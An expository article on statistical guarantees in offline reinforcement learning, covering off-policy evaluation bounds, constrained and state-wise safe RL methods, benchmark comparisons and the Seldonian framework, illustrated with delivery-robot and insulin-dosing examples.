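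No estimator is best on every problem. On mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, Jiang and Li found the doubly robust estimator more accurate than both forms of importance sampling in all four of their settings. On a sailing problem, weighted importance sampling was equally accurate in two of the four settings. Some medical researchers now report several estimates. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four, based on a model, fitted Q evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimator. Agreement between the four is some reassurance, but an error in the records would affect all of them.

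### From an estimate to a bound

For a statistical guarantee, the company needs a figure that the true value exceeds with probability 1 − δ. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives one from n independent episodes:

lower bound = average − b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where b is the largest possible weighted return. Let the return be 1 for a crash-free delivery and 0 for a crash, so that b is 1,024 in the two-action example. With 10,000 deliveries and δ = 0.05, the bound is 12.5 below the estimate. The true share lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is worthless. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take 157 million deliveries.

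The *empirical Bernstein* inequality also uses the observed variance and divides b by n instead of √n. The margin for 10,000 deliveries falls to about 1.7. A margin of 0.1 requires about 900,000 deliveries, or 45 years of records at 20,000 deliveries a year.

Thomas and colleagues improved on this by capping each weighted return at a limit c. Capping never raises the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true average. The margin then depends on c instead of b. They used a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound.

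In a test on 100,000 episodes of a simplified 20-step mountain car task, the largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest observed was about 316. The average weighted return was 0.191, with returns scaled from 0 to 1 before weighting.

| Method | Valid with limited data? | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Yes | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Yes | −129,703 |
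| Anderson, which uses the largest observed value | Yes, if one policy produced all the data | 0.055 |
| Capped bound of Thomas and colleagues | Yes | 0.154 |
| Student's t | Approximately | Not in this test |
| Bootstrap | Approximately | Not in this test |

This is a large improvement, though the new policy was a modification of the old one. Capping the weights doesn't help in the two-action example, because every matching delivery has the same weight, so a cap shrinks the estimate and the margin by the same proportion.

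They also tried the method on a simulator of online advertising that they built with data from a large company's website. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. With 2 million recorded visitors, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement, and with 5 million it was 0.0803. A website with several hundred thousand visitors a day can collect that much data in weeks, but a hospital can't collect so many records that quickly.

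Methods with looser standards of proof need less data. *Student's t* assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a normal distribution. The *bootstrap*, which produced the AI Clinician's bounds, resamples the recorded episodes instead. Both become more accurate as the data grow, but neither has a guarantee for a finite dataset. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh call such methods "semi-safe" in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), and measure how often a nominal 95% lower bound fails by exceeding the true value. On artificial data with a long upper tail, with 20 to 2,000 samples, the capped bound never failed in 100,000 trials. Student's t failed less than 5% of the time with few samples and approached 5% with more. The bootstrap's failure rate stayed near 5% at all sample sizes. When they used the bounds to accept or reject new policies, the error rate was below 0.6%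 for all three methods, and the bootstrap could confirm improvements from as few as 50 episodes.

These results are encouraging for lower bounds on a return, but they don't carry over to upper bounds on a rare harm. For the new policy that crashes on 3% of its deliveries, 75% of logs contain no matching delivery that ends in a crash, so every weighted crash score in those logs is 0. The observed variance is also 0, and every dataset that the bootstrap draws consists of zeros, so both methods return an upper bound of 0%. The bound therefore fails 75% of the time, when it should fail only 5% of the time. The cause is the same long tail. A sample usually misses the few enormous values, so its average is usually too low, which makes a lower bound conservative but can put an upper bound below the true value.

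Hanna and colleagues combined the bootstrap with models and with the weighted doubly robust estimator, and got tighter bounds from less data. In two simulated problems, the error rates stayed around or below 5%, except with extremely small datasets, such as two episodes. When they fitted the wrong kind of model, the purely model-based bound settled well below the true value. They warn that the bound could settle above the true value in another problem, and recommend exact bounds when safety must be strictly guaranteed and there is enough data.

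They also note that weighted estimates are pulled towards the behaviour policy's return. They argue that this does no harm when testing whether the new policy beats the old one, since a bound that drifts towards the old policy's value will still fall short of it. This is a good answer for tests of improvement, but it doesn't help a company that wants fewer than one crash per thousand deliveries. If the company's operators are careful, the estimate for a reckless new policy would be pulled towards their safety record, making the policy look safer than it is.

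All of these bounds also assume that future episodes come from the same environment as the recorded ones. New pavements or a different mix of patients would break that assumption.

### Quantiles, tails and single episodes

*High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) uses the same weights to extend the approach to the variance of the returns, which can help limit how often bad episodes occur. Policy B has a mean return of 11.04 and a variance of 29.8. By Cantelli's inequality, *any* policy with those two values returns −20 or less on at most 3.0% of its episodes, which matches B's crash rate. In practice, the company would have only a lower bound on the mean and an upper bound on the variance, so its limit would be looser.

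An analyst can also estimate the whole distribution of returns. For any number x, the analyst scores each episode as 1 if its return is x or lower and 0 otherwise. The weighted average of these scores estimates the probability of a return that low. Bounds that hold for every x at once then give bounds on quantiles and on conditional value at risk (CVaR). If the upper bound on the probability that B returns −20 is 8%, then B's 10% quantile must be 12, its other possible return, and its CVaR at 10% is at least (0.08 × (−20) + 0.02 × 12)/0.10 = −13.6. The true CVaR is 2.4. The CVaR bound is loose because the 8% bound is loose, which depends on how many recorded episodes carry weight in the average.

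*Conformal prediction* gives an interval for the return of a single future episode. Suppose 10 deliveries in the log match the new policy. If the new policy then makes an eleventh, its return is equally likely to take any rank among the 11, so the chance that it falls below all the others is at most 1 in 11. The lowest of the 10 recorded returns is therefore a valid 90% lower limit. If the weights differ, each recorded return counts in proportion to its weight. Ten matches are too few for a 95% limit, so the method can give only the lowest possible return.

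If the new policy is B, there is a 74% chance that none of the 10 matches ended in a crash. In that case the 90% limit is 12, even though B crashes on 3% of its deliveries. The limit is correct, because it allows one episode in ten to fall below it, but a company can't use it to rule out a harm that occurs in 3% of episodes.

### What if nobody knows the operators' probabilities?

A robot's software can log the probability of each action as it acts, but doctors can't, so analysts of medical records estimate those probabilities with a model of what doctors do. Small errors in the model multiply across steps. If the model gives a probability of 0.55 at each step where the truth is 0.5, a record that matches the policy for 10 steps gets a weight of about 395 instead of 1,024.

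Researchers control the weights in several ways. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* mixes a little uniformly random choice into the fitted model, so that no recorded treatment has a probability near zero. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) caps the weight of an episode of H steps at 1.438^H, or about 690 for 18 steps. These methods make the estimates steadier but add some bias. In weighted importance sampling, nobody knows in advance whether a cap will raise or lower the estimate, whereas the cap of Thomas and colleagues can only lower it.

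Feng and colleagues avoid the probabilities altogether:

1. Choose a family of functions that contains the true Q function of the new policy.
2. Keep every function in the family that agrees with the recorded rewards and transitions to within a tolerance. A concentration inequality gives a tolerance that the true Q function will meet with high probability.
3. Calculate the expected return that each remaining function implies. The lowest and highest values are the bounds.

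The method doesn't use importance weights, so long episodes harm its estimates less. Feng and colleagues report tight intervals on several control benchmarks. But the guarantee holds only if the unknown function belongs to the assumed family, and an engineer can't check whether it does.

The tolerance can also be very large. With γ = 0.95, rewards between 0 and 1, and the similarity measure in their method scaled to at most 1, their general inequality gives a tolerance of about 6.1 for a million records. A function that is 0 everywhere never has an error above 1 on that scale, so it always passes, and the lower bound on the return can't rise above 0. Getting the tolerance below 1 takes about 38 million records.

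### Causes missing from the records

Suppose the pavement is icy on half of all days. The operators see the ice, but the log doesn't record it. They drive fast on 10% of icy days and 90% of dry ones. Fast driving causes a crash on 10% of icy days and 1% of dry days, so a policy that always drives fast would crash 5.5% of the time. But most of the fast deliveries in the log were on dry days, so their crash rate is only 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%.

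An analyst who knows only that operators drive fast half the time will estimate 1.9%. More data will narrow the confidence interval around 1.9%, making the bound more misleading.

The best remedy is to record the cause. If software made the original decisions, the company can log everything the software took into account, which largely removes the problem. For human decisions, the usual approach is *sensitivity analysis*, which estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion.

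For example, the analyst might assume that the hidden cause at most doubles or halves the odds of driving fast. The probability behind any fast delivery in the log then lies between one third and two thirds, so its weight lies between 1.5 and 3 instead of exactly 2. If every crash had a weight of 3, the crash rate would reach its upper limit of 1.9% × 1.5 = 2.85%. This limit is below the true rate of 5.5% because the ice in this example changes the odds by a factor of nine. Allowing for that factor raises the limit to 9.5%, which covers the true rate. The analyst has to choose the factor from knowledge of the problem, since it can't be estimated from the log. The uncertainty also multiplies with every decision. If a hidden cause could double the odds at each of 10 steps, the limit would be up to 58 times the estimate.

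The *E-value* is a common summary of how strongly a hidden cause would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain a result away. Rhee shows that a policy can pass this check even when its apparent gain comes from bias. Patients with severe strokes get different treatment and also end up more disabled. The reward was based on disability after three months, so it largely reflected how severe the stroke had been. With a penalty for early deterioration added to the reward, fitted Q evaluation estimated the policy's value at 0.0101 above the doctors' (p = 0.0002), with an E-value of 18.37.

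Rhee then removed the part of the reward that a patient's condition on arrival could predict. The gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291). The E-value had not revealed the problem because it concerns unrecorded causes, and stroke severity was recorded.

The E-value of 18.37 is less impressive than it looks. Rhee's conversion divides the gain by its standard error, so a more precise estimate gets a higher E-value even if the effect is no larger. Rhee also presents the adjusted reward as a stress test, not as a correct estimate of the treatment's benefit. But the pattern recurred when the outcome was disability after one year, where a gain of 0.0133 became a loss of 0.0004.

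### Choosing settings without a simulator

An engineer who has no simulator for tuning an algorithm's settings, such as α in Conservative Q-Learning, can use off-policy evaluation to rank the resulting policies. But the top policy may again rank first because its estimate was lucky. If the engineer tests 20 unsafe policies separately at the 95% level, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Allowing each test an error probability of only δ/20 restores the guarantee, and so does choosing one policy first and testing it on data not used to choose it.

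The evaluation methods have their own settings, which are harder to choose than those in ordinary machine learning. An engineer who predicts tomorrow's temperature can later compare the prediction with the actual temperature. But *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains that the log contains no true Q values, so an engineer can't measure the error of a Q function directly.

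Using the squared distance between Q(s, a) and its target on held-out records as a substitute can favour the wrong function. Suppose a crossing leads with equal probability to a street worth 0 or a street worth 10, with no discounting. The true Q function gives the crossing 5 and the streets 0 and 10. Its squared error is 25 at the crossing, because the next street's value is always 5 away from the average, and 0 on the streets. A false Q function gives the crossing 5 and the streets 2.5 and 7.5. Its squared error is 6.25 at the crossing and 6.25 on the street that follows, for a total of 12.5. This is lower than the true function's 25, even though the false function's value for the bad street is too high. The squared error includes the natural variation in what happens next, and a function can reduce that part by giving good and bad outcomes values that are too close together.

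Van der Laan and colleagues propose a tournament instead. For each candidate Q function, they take the unsquared errors on held-out records, multiply them by the candidate's difference from each rival, and average the products. A large average means the candidate's errors follow a pattern that comparison with a rival reveals. They then subtract a penalty that depends on the size of the difference and choose the candidate whose largest result across rivals is smallest. They prove that, under certain conditions, the chosen candidate's error is close to that of the best candidate. In their experiments, the method was competitive with an earlier tournament and often more accurate on a simulated hopping robot.

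Van der Laan and colleagues show that a version of the earlier tournament can choose badly when the candidates differ mainly in rare states that the held-out sample misses, and states that lead to a crash are often among those missed. The guarantee for their own method is also relative to the set of candidates, so if every candidate overrates full speed at the kerb, the tournament will select one that does.

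## Does adding a safety constraint supply the missing assurance?

Off-policy evaluation checks a policy after training. An engineer can also give the algorithm a limit, during training, on how much harm the policy may cause. The delivery company would then state how much harm it accepts instead of deciding how many points to deduct for a crash. Q-learning has no input for such a limit. Most research on "safe" offline reinforcement learning takes this approach of setting a limit during training.

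### Costs and a budget

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds two items to the ordinary kind: a cost c for each step, recorded separately from the reward, and a budget κ for the total cost of an episode. The problem becomes

maximise E[ total reward ] subject to E[ total cost ] ≤ κ

Both expectations are averages over the episodes that the policy would produce. Suppose each step the robot spends within half a metre of a pedestrian has a cost of 1, and κ is 20. The constraint then allows the policy to average up to 20 such steps per delivery. Every record in the dataset also needs a fifth entry for the cost.

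### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual method turns the budget back into a penalty. It scores each step as r − λc, where the *multiplier* λ is the price of one unit of cost, and adjusts that price as training goes on:

1. Train one network to estimate future reward and another to estimate future cost, both from the records.
2. Improve the policy, using estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost.
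3. Estimate the policy's total cost Ĉ, and replace λ with max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − κ)), where η is a small step size.
4. Repeat until the numbers settle.

With a step size of η = 0.01 and a cost budget of κ = 20, an estimated cost of 35 raises λ by 0.15, and an estimated cost of 15 lowers it by 0.05. If every estimate were exact, λ would settle near the value at which the best policy just meets the budget.

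Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for a simulated drone with five fixed multipliers between 0 and 5. From the smallest multiplier to the largest, the policies' safety costs were 18.18, 16.52, 2.47, 0 and 0 times the budget, while the reward fell from 0.90 to 0.39. They measured these costs by flying the drone in a simulator, which an engineer with only a log couldn't do. Chemingui and colleagues reject fixed multipliers partly for this reason.

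The O3SRL algorithm chooses among a few values of λ during training and adjusts how heavily it favors each one. The engineer still has to set the largest value, and the policy's safety depends heavily on that choice. With a maximum of 2, the drone's policy used 13.32 times its safety budget, compared with 0.23 times with a maximum of 5.

### The budget applies to an estimate

Step 3 has to use an estimate of the policy's cost because the true cost is unknown. If the network estimates a cost of 15 for a policy that really costs 35, λ falls with every update until it reaches 0, and from then on the algorithm ignores cost. Overestimating the cost makes the policy overly conservative. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo et al., 2023) considers these errors the key difficulty for methods based on Q-learning. It argues that small biases in value estimates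 rarely matter much in ordinary offline learning but become important when there is a threshold.

The algorithm also favours policies whose cost is underestimated, because it selects for high reward among policies whose estimated cost is within budget. Picking the policy with the highest estimated return similarly favours policies whose return is overestimated.

Checking the policy on separate records would correct for this, but the loop above uses the same records to train the policy and to check it. The resulting policy therefore has a budget but no stated failure probability δ.

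### Two ways to spend a budget of 20

Now suppose the estimate is perfect. One policy costs 20 on every delivery. Another costs 0 on 90% of deliveries and 200 on the other 10%, so its expected cost is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 200 = 20

Both policies meet the budget exactly. But at 20,000 deliveries a year, the second policy has the robot spend 200 steps too close to pedestrians on each of about 2,000 deliveries.

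The budget does limit such episodes. Costs can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality, a policy with an expected cost of at most 20 can reach a cost of 200 on at most 10% of its episodes, which is the second policy's rate.

The company can express the limit it wanted by defining the cost differently. If a crash ends the episode and has a cost of 1, and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected total cost is the crash rate. A budget of 0.001 then allows an average of one crash per thousand deliveries. But a log of a few thousand careful deliveries may contain no crashes. The cost network would then learn to predict 0 everywhere, and λ would never rise.

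### The DSRL benchmark

Liu and colleagues built DSRL, a collection of datasets for comparing these methods. It covers 38 simulated tasks, including moving a robot to a goal, making a robot run under a speed limit, and driving a car in traffic. To create the data, they trained safe reinforcement learning algorithms *online* in the simulators, with a range of budgets, and kept over 75,000 varied episodes. The datasets therefore contain plenty of both careful and reckless behaviour, all with cost labels, unlike the logs that a company with careful operators would have.

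Researchers run each finished policy in the simulator and divide its average cost by the budget. They call the result safe if this ratio is at most 1. In the original protocol, the ratio is an average over three budgets, three training runs per budget and 20 episodes per policy. A method with ratios of 0.4 and 0.5 for the two looser budgets and 2 for the strictest would still count as safe, because its average is 0.97. Two later studies use a single strict budget of 5 or 10 for each task (Chemingui and colleagues; Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*).

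Three runs of 20 episodes each are a fairly weak test. Suppose every run produces a policy that has a cost of 200 on 15% of episodes and zero on the rest. Its expected cost is then 30, which exceeds the budget of 20, but the average over 60 episodes would still be within budget about 18% of the time.

The table gives the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was within budget. It includes results from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, who tested 12 tasks. The methods work as follows:

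- BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a multiplier to existing offline algorithms.
- COptiDICE reweights the records to match the states and actions of a policy that meets the budget.
- CPQ treats unrecorded actions as unsafe.
- CDT is a sequence model that continues an episode towards a requested return and cost.
- LSPC is the method of Koirala and colleagues, tested earlier on driving scenarios.
- FISOR and FOCAL assess safety state by state.

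| Method | Liu and colleagues, 23 tasks | Chemingui and colleagues, 8 tasks | Yang and colleagues, 12 tasks | Keswani and colleagues, 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 6 | – | – | 0 |
| Imitation of episodes within budget | 19 | 1 | 9 | – |
| BCQ-Lag | 7 | – | – | 1 |
| BEAR-Lag | 7 | 1 | – | – |
| COptiDICE | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| CPQ | 11 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| CDT | 13 | 2 | – | 10 |
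| LSPC | – | – | 12 | 15 |
| FISOR | – | 6 | 12 | 26 |
| O3SRL | – | 8 | – | – |
| LexiSafe | – | – | 12 | – |
| FOCAL | – | – | – | 26 |

In a 2023 comparison, imitating only the episodes that stayed within budget met the budget more often than any of the dedicated algorithms, although it earned low rewards. Under the strict budget used by Chemingui and colleagues, this method succeeded on only one task in eight. Yang and colleagues point out that its effectiveness depends on how many safe episodes the data contain. Certified selection of training data, covered in a later section, develops this method further.

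Some of the successes come with very poor task performance. CPQ's 12 tasks in the last column include all nine driving tasks, where its cars earned less reward than the worst episode in the data. The newer methods are an improvement because they usually meet strict budgets and still earn a reasonable reward.

A "safe" entry can include an unsafe policy. On a task with a running drone, O3SRL's three training runs had an average cost of 0.68 times the budget, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, these figures are possible only if two policies cost about 0 and the third cost about 2.04 times the budget. FOCAL's result on one of the car tasks, 0.65 ± 1.10, likewise implies that one of its three policies cost about 1.9 times the budget. A company that trained only one policy could have ended up with either of these over-budget policies.

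The results also depend on who runs the experiment. In tests by Keswani and colleagues, FISOR met the budget on all 26 tasks. Chemingui and colleagues ran it on seven tasks besides the eight in the table, and it met the budget on only four of them. On two of the other three, its cost was 15 and 18 times the budget. On the running drone, where both studies set a budget of 5, FISOR's cost was 0.55 times the budget in one study and 2.52 times in the other.

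### Safety state by state

Keswani and colleagues object that a limit on expected cost restricts total harm without addressing individual states. Their method, FOCAL, builds on FISOR and uses *feasibility*. A state is feasible if some policy could avoid every violation from that state onward. If a robot is five metres from a pedestrian and needs six metres to brake, its state is infeasible even though it has not yet hit anyone.

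1. Give each recorded state a hazard value of −1 if its cost is zero and 25 if it isn't.
2. Train a network to estimate the worst hazard value still to come, assuming the safer of the recorded actions. States with an estimate of 0 or less count as feasible.
3. Train the policy to increase reward in feasible states and to reduce hazard in infeasible ones, while staying close to the recorded actions.
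4. At run time, generate several possible actions, discard those with an estimated hazard above 0, and take the one with the highest estimated reward. If none is left, take the least hazardous.

This separates the two goals without a multiplier, and FOCAL earned more than FISOR on average in two of the three groups of tasks. But step 2 becomes less strict when outcomes depend on chance. The network minimises a squared error, so it learns an average over what happens next. Ignoring discounting, if a fraction p of episodes from some state will include a violation, even a perfectly trained network estimates

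25p − (1 − p) = 26p − 1

This is below 0 whenever p is below 1/26, or about 3.8%. Policy B crashes on 3% of its runs, so its starting state would count as feasible. In a random environment, "feasible" therefore means that the estimated chance of a violation is below a threshold set by the choice of 25.

Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the filter in step 4 reduces violations without eliminating them, because the hazard network learns from limited data. They also note that their results show average cost, not safety in every state. They prove a bound on the estimated hazard of the actions the policy learns to imitate, but it doesn't cover the actions the policy generates at run time.

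### Safety first, then reward

LexiSafe first trains a policy to minimise cost, then fine-tunes the same network to increase reward, using a multiplier to preserve what it learned about cost. The name comes from *lexicographic* order, the dictionary rule of comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same.

The method can also handle several harms ranked by priority. In a driving simulator, Yang and colleagues trained a policy to avoid crashes, then to keep to the speed limit, and finally to earn reward. Higher-priority costs stayed within their limits while the policy learned the next goal. For comparison, they combined the costs and reward into one weighted sum and tried crash weights from 10 to 5,000, but none gave a satisfactory policy. This supports ranking the harms instead of searching for the right penalty.

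Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the new policy's cost from a random batch of the dataset, but the batch reflects what the *behaviour* policy did. If careful operators stayed within budget, the multiplier λ will remain at 0 however high the new policy's cost is.

They also prove a bound on cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of the policy from the first phase is at most

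κ + constant × c_max × √( C × (d × L × log d + log(1/δ)) ) / ( (1 − γ)² × √N )

Here c_max is the largest possible cost of one step, C measures coverage, d and L are the numbers of parameters and layers in the network, and N is the number of records. This has the form of a statistical guarantee, and it concerns cost instead of reward. With the paper's γ of 0.995, a network with 20,000 parameters and three layers, a million records, perfect coverage (C = 1), a c_max of 1, and the unspecified constant set to 1, the extra term is about 31,000. No policy in this setting can have a discounted cost above 200, and getting the term down to 200 would take about 24 billion records.

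Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be loose and that C is hard to estimate. A bigger problem is that the bound covers the policy from the first phase, but the company would deploy the one from the second. They *assume* that fine-tuning preserves safety. Their theorem about the amount of data needed combines a bound on the first policy's cost with a bound on the second policy's reward, so it doesn't limit the cost of the returned policy.

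### Limiting the tail of the cost

A constraint on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the cost would reject the policy that has a cost of 200 on a tenth of its deliveries, because the average cost over its worst 10% of episodes is 200, ten times the budget. Keeping the CVaR at 10% to at most 20 also limits how often a policy can exceed the budget, to at most 10% of its episodes.

An offline algorithm can apply this idea by estimating a range of quantiles instead of a single mean and choosing actions by the average of the worst quantiles. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on worst-case and percentile risk, but none of the seven methods they compare takes a limit on the tail as an input.

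The main obstacle is the lack of data in the tail. In a log of 1,000 episodes, the worst 1% is only 10 episodes, and even fewer would count towards an estimate for a new policy that acts differently. If the log contains no costly episodes, the estimated CVaR is 0 at every level, so the constraint appears to hold for the same reason that the crash rate appeared to be zero. Optimising the tail gives the algorithm a better objective, but it doesn't give the estimate a margin of error.

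### What do the theorems about cost cover?

Chemingui and colleagues prove that the general version of O3SRL comes close to the best solution of the constrained problem. Its solution is a collection of policies from all the rounds of training, and the budget applies to their average cost. If half of them cost 0 and the other half 40, the collection meets a budget of 20. The proof also assumes an offline learning algorithm whose error is small on average over possible datasets, which is weaker than a bound that holds with high probability. In their experiments, Chemingui and colleagues ran only ten small updates per round and kept just the last policy to save time and memory, so the theorem doesn't cover the policy they kept.

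In *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) prove a result closer to what the delivery company needs. Their algorithm, WSAC, extends ATAC, in which a critic is trained to make the new policy look bad compared with an existing one. WSAC has two such critics, one for reward and one for cost. Wei and colleagues show that its policy can match or beat any given reference policy on expected reward while keeping the same level of safety, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

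A company with careful operators could use them as the reference. WSAC still penalises cost, and the engineer has to choose its settings, but Wei and colleagues show that the guarantee holds over a broad range of the settings that control pessimism. The theorem also requires data covering only the policy WSAC is compared with. Two earlier results for constrained problems needed data covering every policy, and Wei and colleagues object that this would mean collecting data from every dangerous state and action.

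The theorem has other conditions:

- The records are independent draws.
- There are finitely many actions.
- The critics can closely represent the true reward and cost functions of every candidate policy.
- The method for improving the policy has a guarantee of its own.

"The same level of safety" means the same expected discounted cost. Ignoring discounting, a policy that costs 0 on 90% of deliveries and 200 on the other 10% is therefore as safe as operators whose deliveries all cost 20. Wei and colleagues tested a practical version of WSAC on continuous control tasks, and it did better than the other methods on a range of them. This is evidence for the design, but the theorem doesn't cover these tasks because it assumes finitely many possible actions and they have infinitely many.

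For sepsis treatment, Yan and colleagues combine two constraints in a method called OGSRL. One limits expected safety risks, such as low blood pressure. The other uses a classifier, the "guardian", to mark combinations of patient condition and treatment that lie outside the data, and allows only policies that rarely reach them. Conservative Q-Learning penalises unfamiliar treatments but not the unfamiliar patient conditions that familiar treatments may lead to.

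Yan and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, a patient treated under the policy stays within the range of the data for a set number of steps. This guarantee about whole episodes is more specific than a bound on average cost. But the data requirement printed in their 2025 preprint is hard to believe. With δ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.01 between the classifier's two coverage settings, 13 records would be enough, however many variables describe a patient. The formula squares the number of records, whereas Hoeffding's inequality, the usual tool for such proportions, squares the gap. Squaring the gap would raise the requirement to about 15,000 records, so the printed formula may contain a slip.

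Staying within the data doesn't make a patient safe, because doctors' records include dangerous conditions. That is why the method also needs the cost constraint, which the algorithm checks in a model fitted to the records. A further theorem limits how far the cost in the model can be from the true cost. Its error term includes

h^ζ + √( log(1/δ) / (N × h^(2n + m)) )

where h is the width over which the model smooths the data, ζ is at most 1, and n and m are the numbers of patient variables and treatment variables. Take ten patient variables and two drug doses, all scaled from 0 to 1, with h = 0.1, ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05. To bring the second part down to 0.1 as well, a hospital would need about 3 × 10²⁴ records. The theorem then multiplies the sum by a factor that grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and by an unspecified constant.

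The proofs about the guardian use a classifier built from polynomials. In practice, Yan and colleagues replace it with a kernel-based approximation, which is easier to implement and works better with large datasets, but those proofs don't apply to the approximation.

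## How can an algorithm test its policy and refuse to return one?

Constrained methods mostly check a policy's cost on the same records used to train it. Thomas and colleagues instead build a statistical test of the policy into the learning algorithm. If the policy fails the test, the algorithm returns *No Solution Found* rather than a policy.

### The Seldonian framework

Machine learning researchers usually define a score for solutions, then build an algorithm that looks for a high-scoring one. Thomas and colleagues start with what the *algorithm* has to achieve. Among all the algorithms a designer could build, they want one that finds good solutions and also satisfies

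Pr( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each harm i

The delivery company lacked this guarantee, which applies separately to each kind of harm. The company could set δ to 0.01 for collisions and 0.1 for blocked doorways. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that meets such constraints *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The algorithm should try to find a good policy, but it doesn't have to find the best one.

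The framework moves the hard work from the user to the designer, who has to build an algorithm that handles many definitions of harm without knowing which one the user will choose. Users can define harm by marking harmful episodes or in other ways, such as typing an inequality. According to UMass, a version for predicting students' grades lets the user require that the false negative rates for men and women differ by at most 0.1. Safe policy improvement is a special case in which the only harm is a lower expected return.

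The usual design has four steps:

1. Divide the dataset into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. Use D₁ to choose one policy that has a high estimated return and looks likely to pass the test. This is *candidate selection*.
3. Use D₂ to calculate an upper bound on g for that policy, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the *safety test*.
4. Return the policy if the bound is 0 or lower. Otherwise return No Solution Found.

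The algorithm fails only if it returns a policy whose true g is above 0. It returns a policy only if the bound is 0 or lower, so it can fail only if the bound lies below the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. This argument doesn't depend on how step 2 chooses the candidate, so the candidate can come from Conservative Q-Learning, a constrained method or an engineer's guess. A bad method leads to more refusals, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

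The algorithm should choose a candidate that it predicts will pass the test. Suppose the company accepts a crash rate of up to 2%, and D₂ will contain 1,000 deliveries that are informative about the candidate. On D₁, a fast policy has an estimated crash rate of 1.8% and a slower one 1.2%. With a margin of error based on 1,000 deliveries, their upper bounds would be about 2.5% and 1.8%. The algorithm should therefore submit the slower policy for testing, even though the fast one earns more and has an estimated crash rate below 2%.

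A policy that passes a 95% test is not necessarily 95% likely to be safe, because a refusal also counts as a success under the guarantee. Suppose the company allows at most one crash in 1,000 deliveries, and every available policy crashes slightly more often than that. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm would refuse to return a policy on at least 95% of datasets and return an unsafe one on up to 5%. The guarantee would hold even though every policy the algorithm returned would be unsafe.

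### Separate records for the test

The proof requires a bound that is valid for the policy under test. If an engineer picks that policy because it did well on D₂, the bound no longer has its stated error rate. The policy's results may be due to luck, as they were for the winner among the ten copies of policy B.

A company that fixes a short list of ℓ policies in advance does not need to split the data. It can test each policy on the whole dataset with a failure probability of δ/ℓ. The probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, ℓ × δ/ℓ = δ, even if the tests are not independent. All the bounds therefore hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the company can pick any policy that passes.

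The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of policies tested. To certify a crash rate below one in a thousand with δ = 0.05, a single policy needs 2,995 relevant deliveries without a crash. With 20 policies on the list, each needs 5,989, and with 1,000 policies, each needs 9,899. Testing 20 policies on all the data therefore takes about as much data as testing one policy on half of it. But an algorithm that searches over neural network weights has infinitely many possible policies, so the designer has to split the data between choosing a policy and testing it.

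An engineer who gets No Solution Found might change a setting, train again and repeat the test on the same D₂. This invalidates the guarantee, because the engineer is testing more candidates without lowering δ to allow for them. To keep the guarantee, the engineer has to use new records for each retry or divide δ among a planned number of attempts.

### Insulin before meals

Thomas and colleagues tested the framework on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies don't make enough insulin, so they inject it before meals. Too little insulin leaves their blood sugar high, which causes long-term damage, while too much can lower it enough to cause confusion, coma or death. Severe episodes of low blood sugar can triple mortality over five years.

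A *bolus calculator* recommends a dose before each meal:

dose = carbohydrate in the meal / CR + (blood sugar − target) / CF

CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is how far one unit lowers blood sugar, in mg/dL. Both differ from person to person. Suppose a patient with a blood sugar of 158 mg/dL and a target of 108 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. If CR = 10 and CF = 20, the dose is 60/10 + (158 − 108)/20 = 8.5 units.

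An episode is one day. Each day, the old policy draws CR and CF at random from a range, and each candidate is a different way of drawing them from within that range. The reward penalises both high and low blood sugar. A separate harm score counts only low blood sugar, with particularly large values for dangerous lows, so good control of high blood sugar can't make up for them. The constraint compares the policies:

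g(new policy) = expected harm score under the new policy − expected harm score under the old policy

The reinforcement learning algorithm in this study takes a short list of ℓ candidates, so it doesn't split the data. It works as follows:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the old policy's expected harm from the recorded days.
2. Reweight the same days by importance sampling, and calculate an upper bound on each candidate's expected harm.
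3. Keep the candidates whose upper bound is no higher than the old policy's lower bound.
4. Return the remaining candidate with the highest estimated reward, or No Solution Found if none remains.

There are ℓ + 1 bounds, so each gets a failure probability of δ/(ℓ + 1). With four candidates and δ = 0.05, that is 0.01 per bound. A candidate that is only slightly less harmful than the old policy needs a lot of data to separate the two bounds and pass the test.

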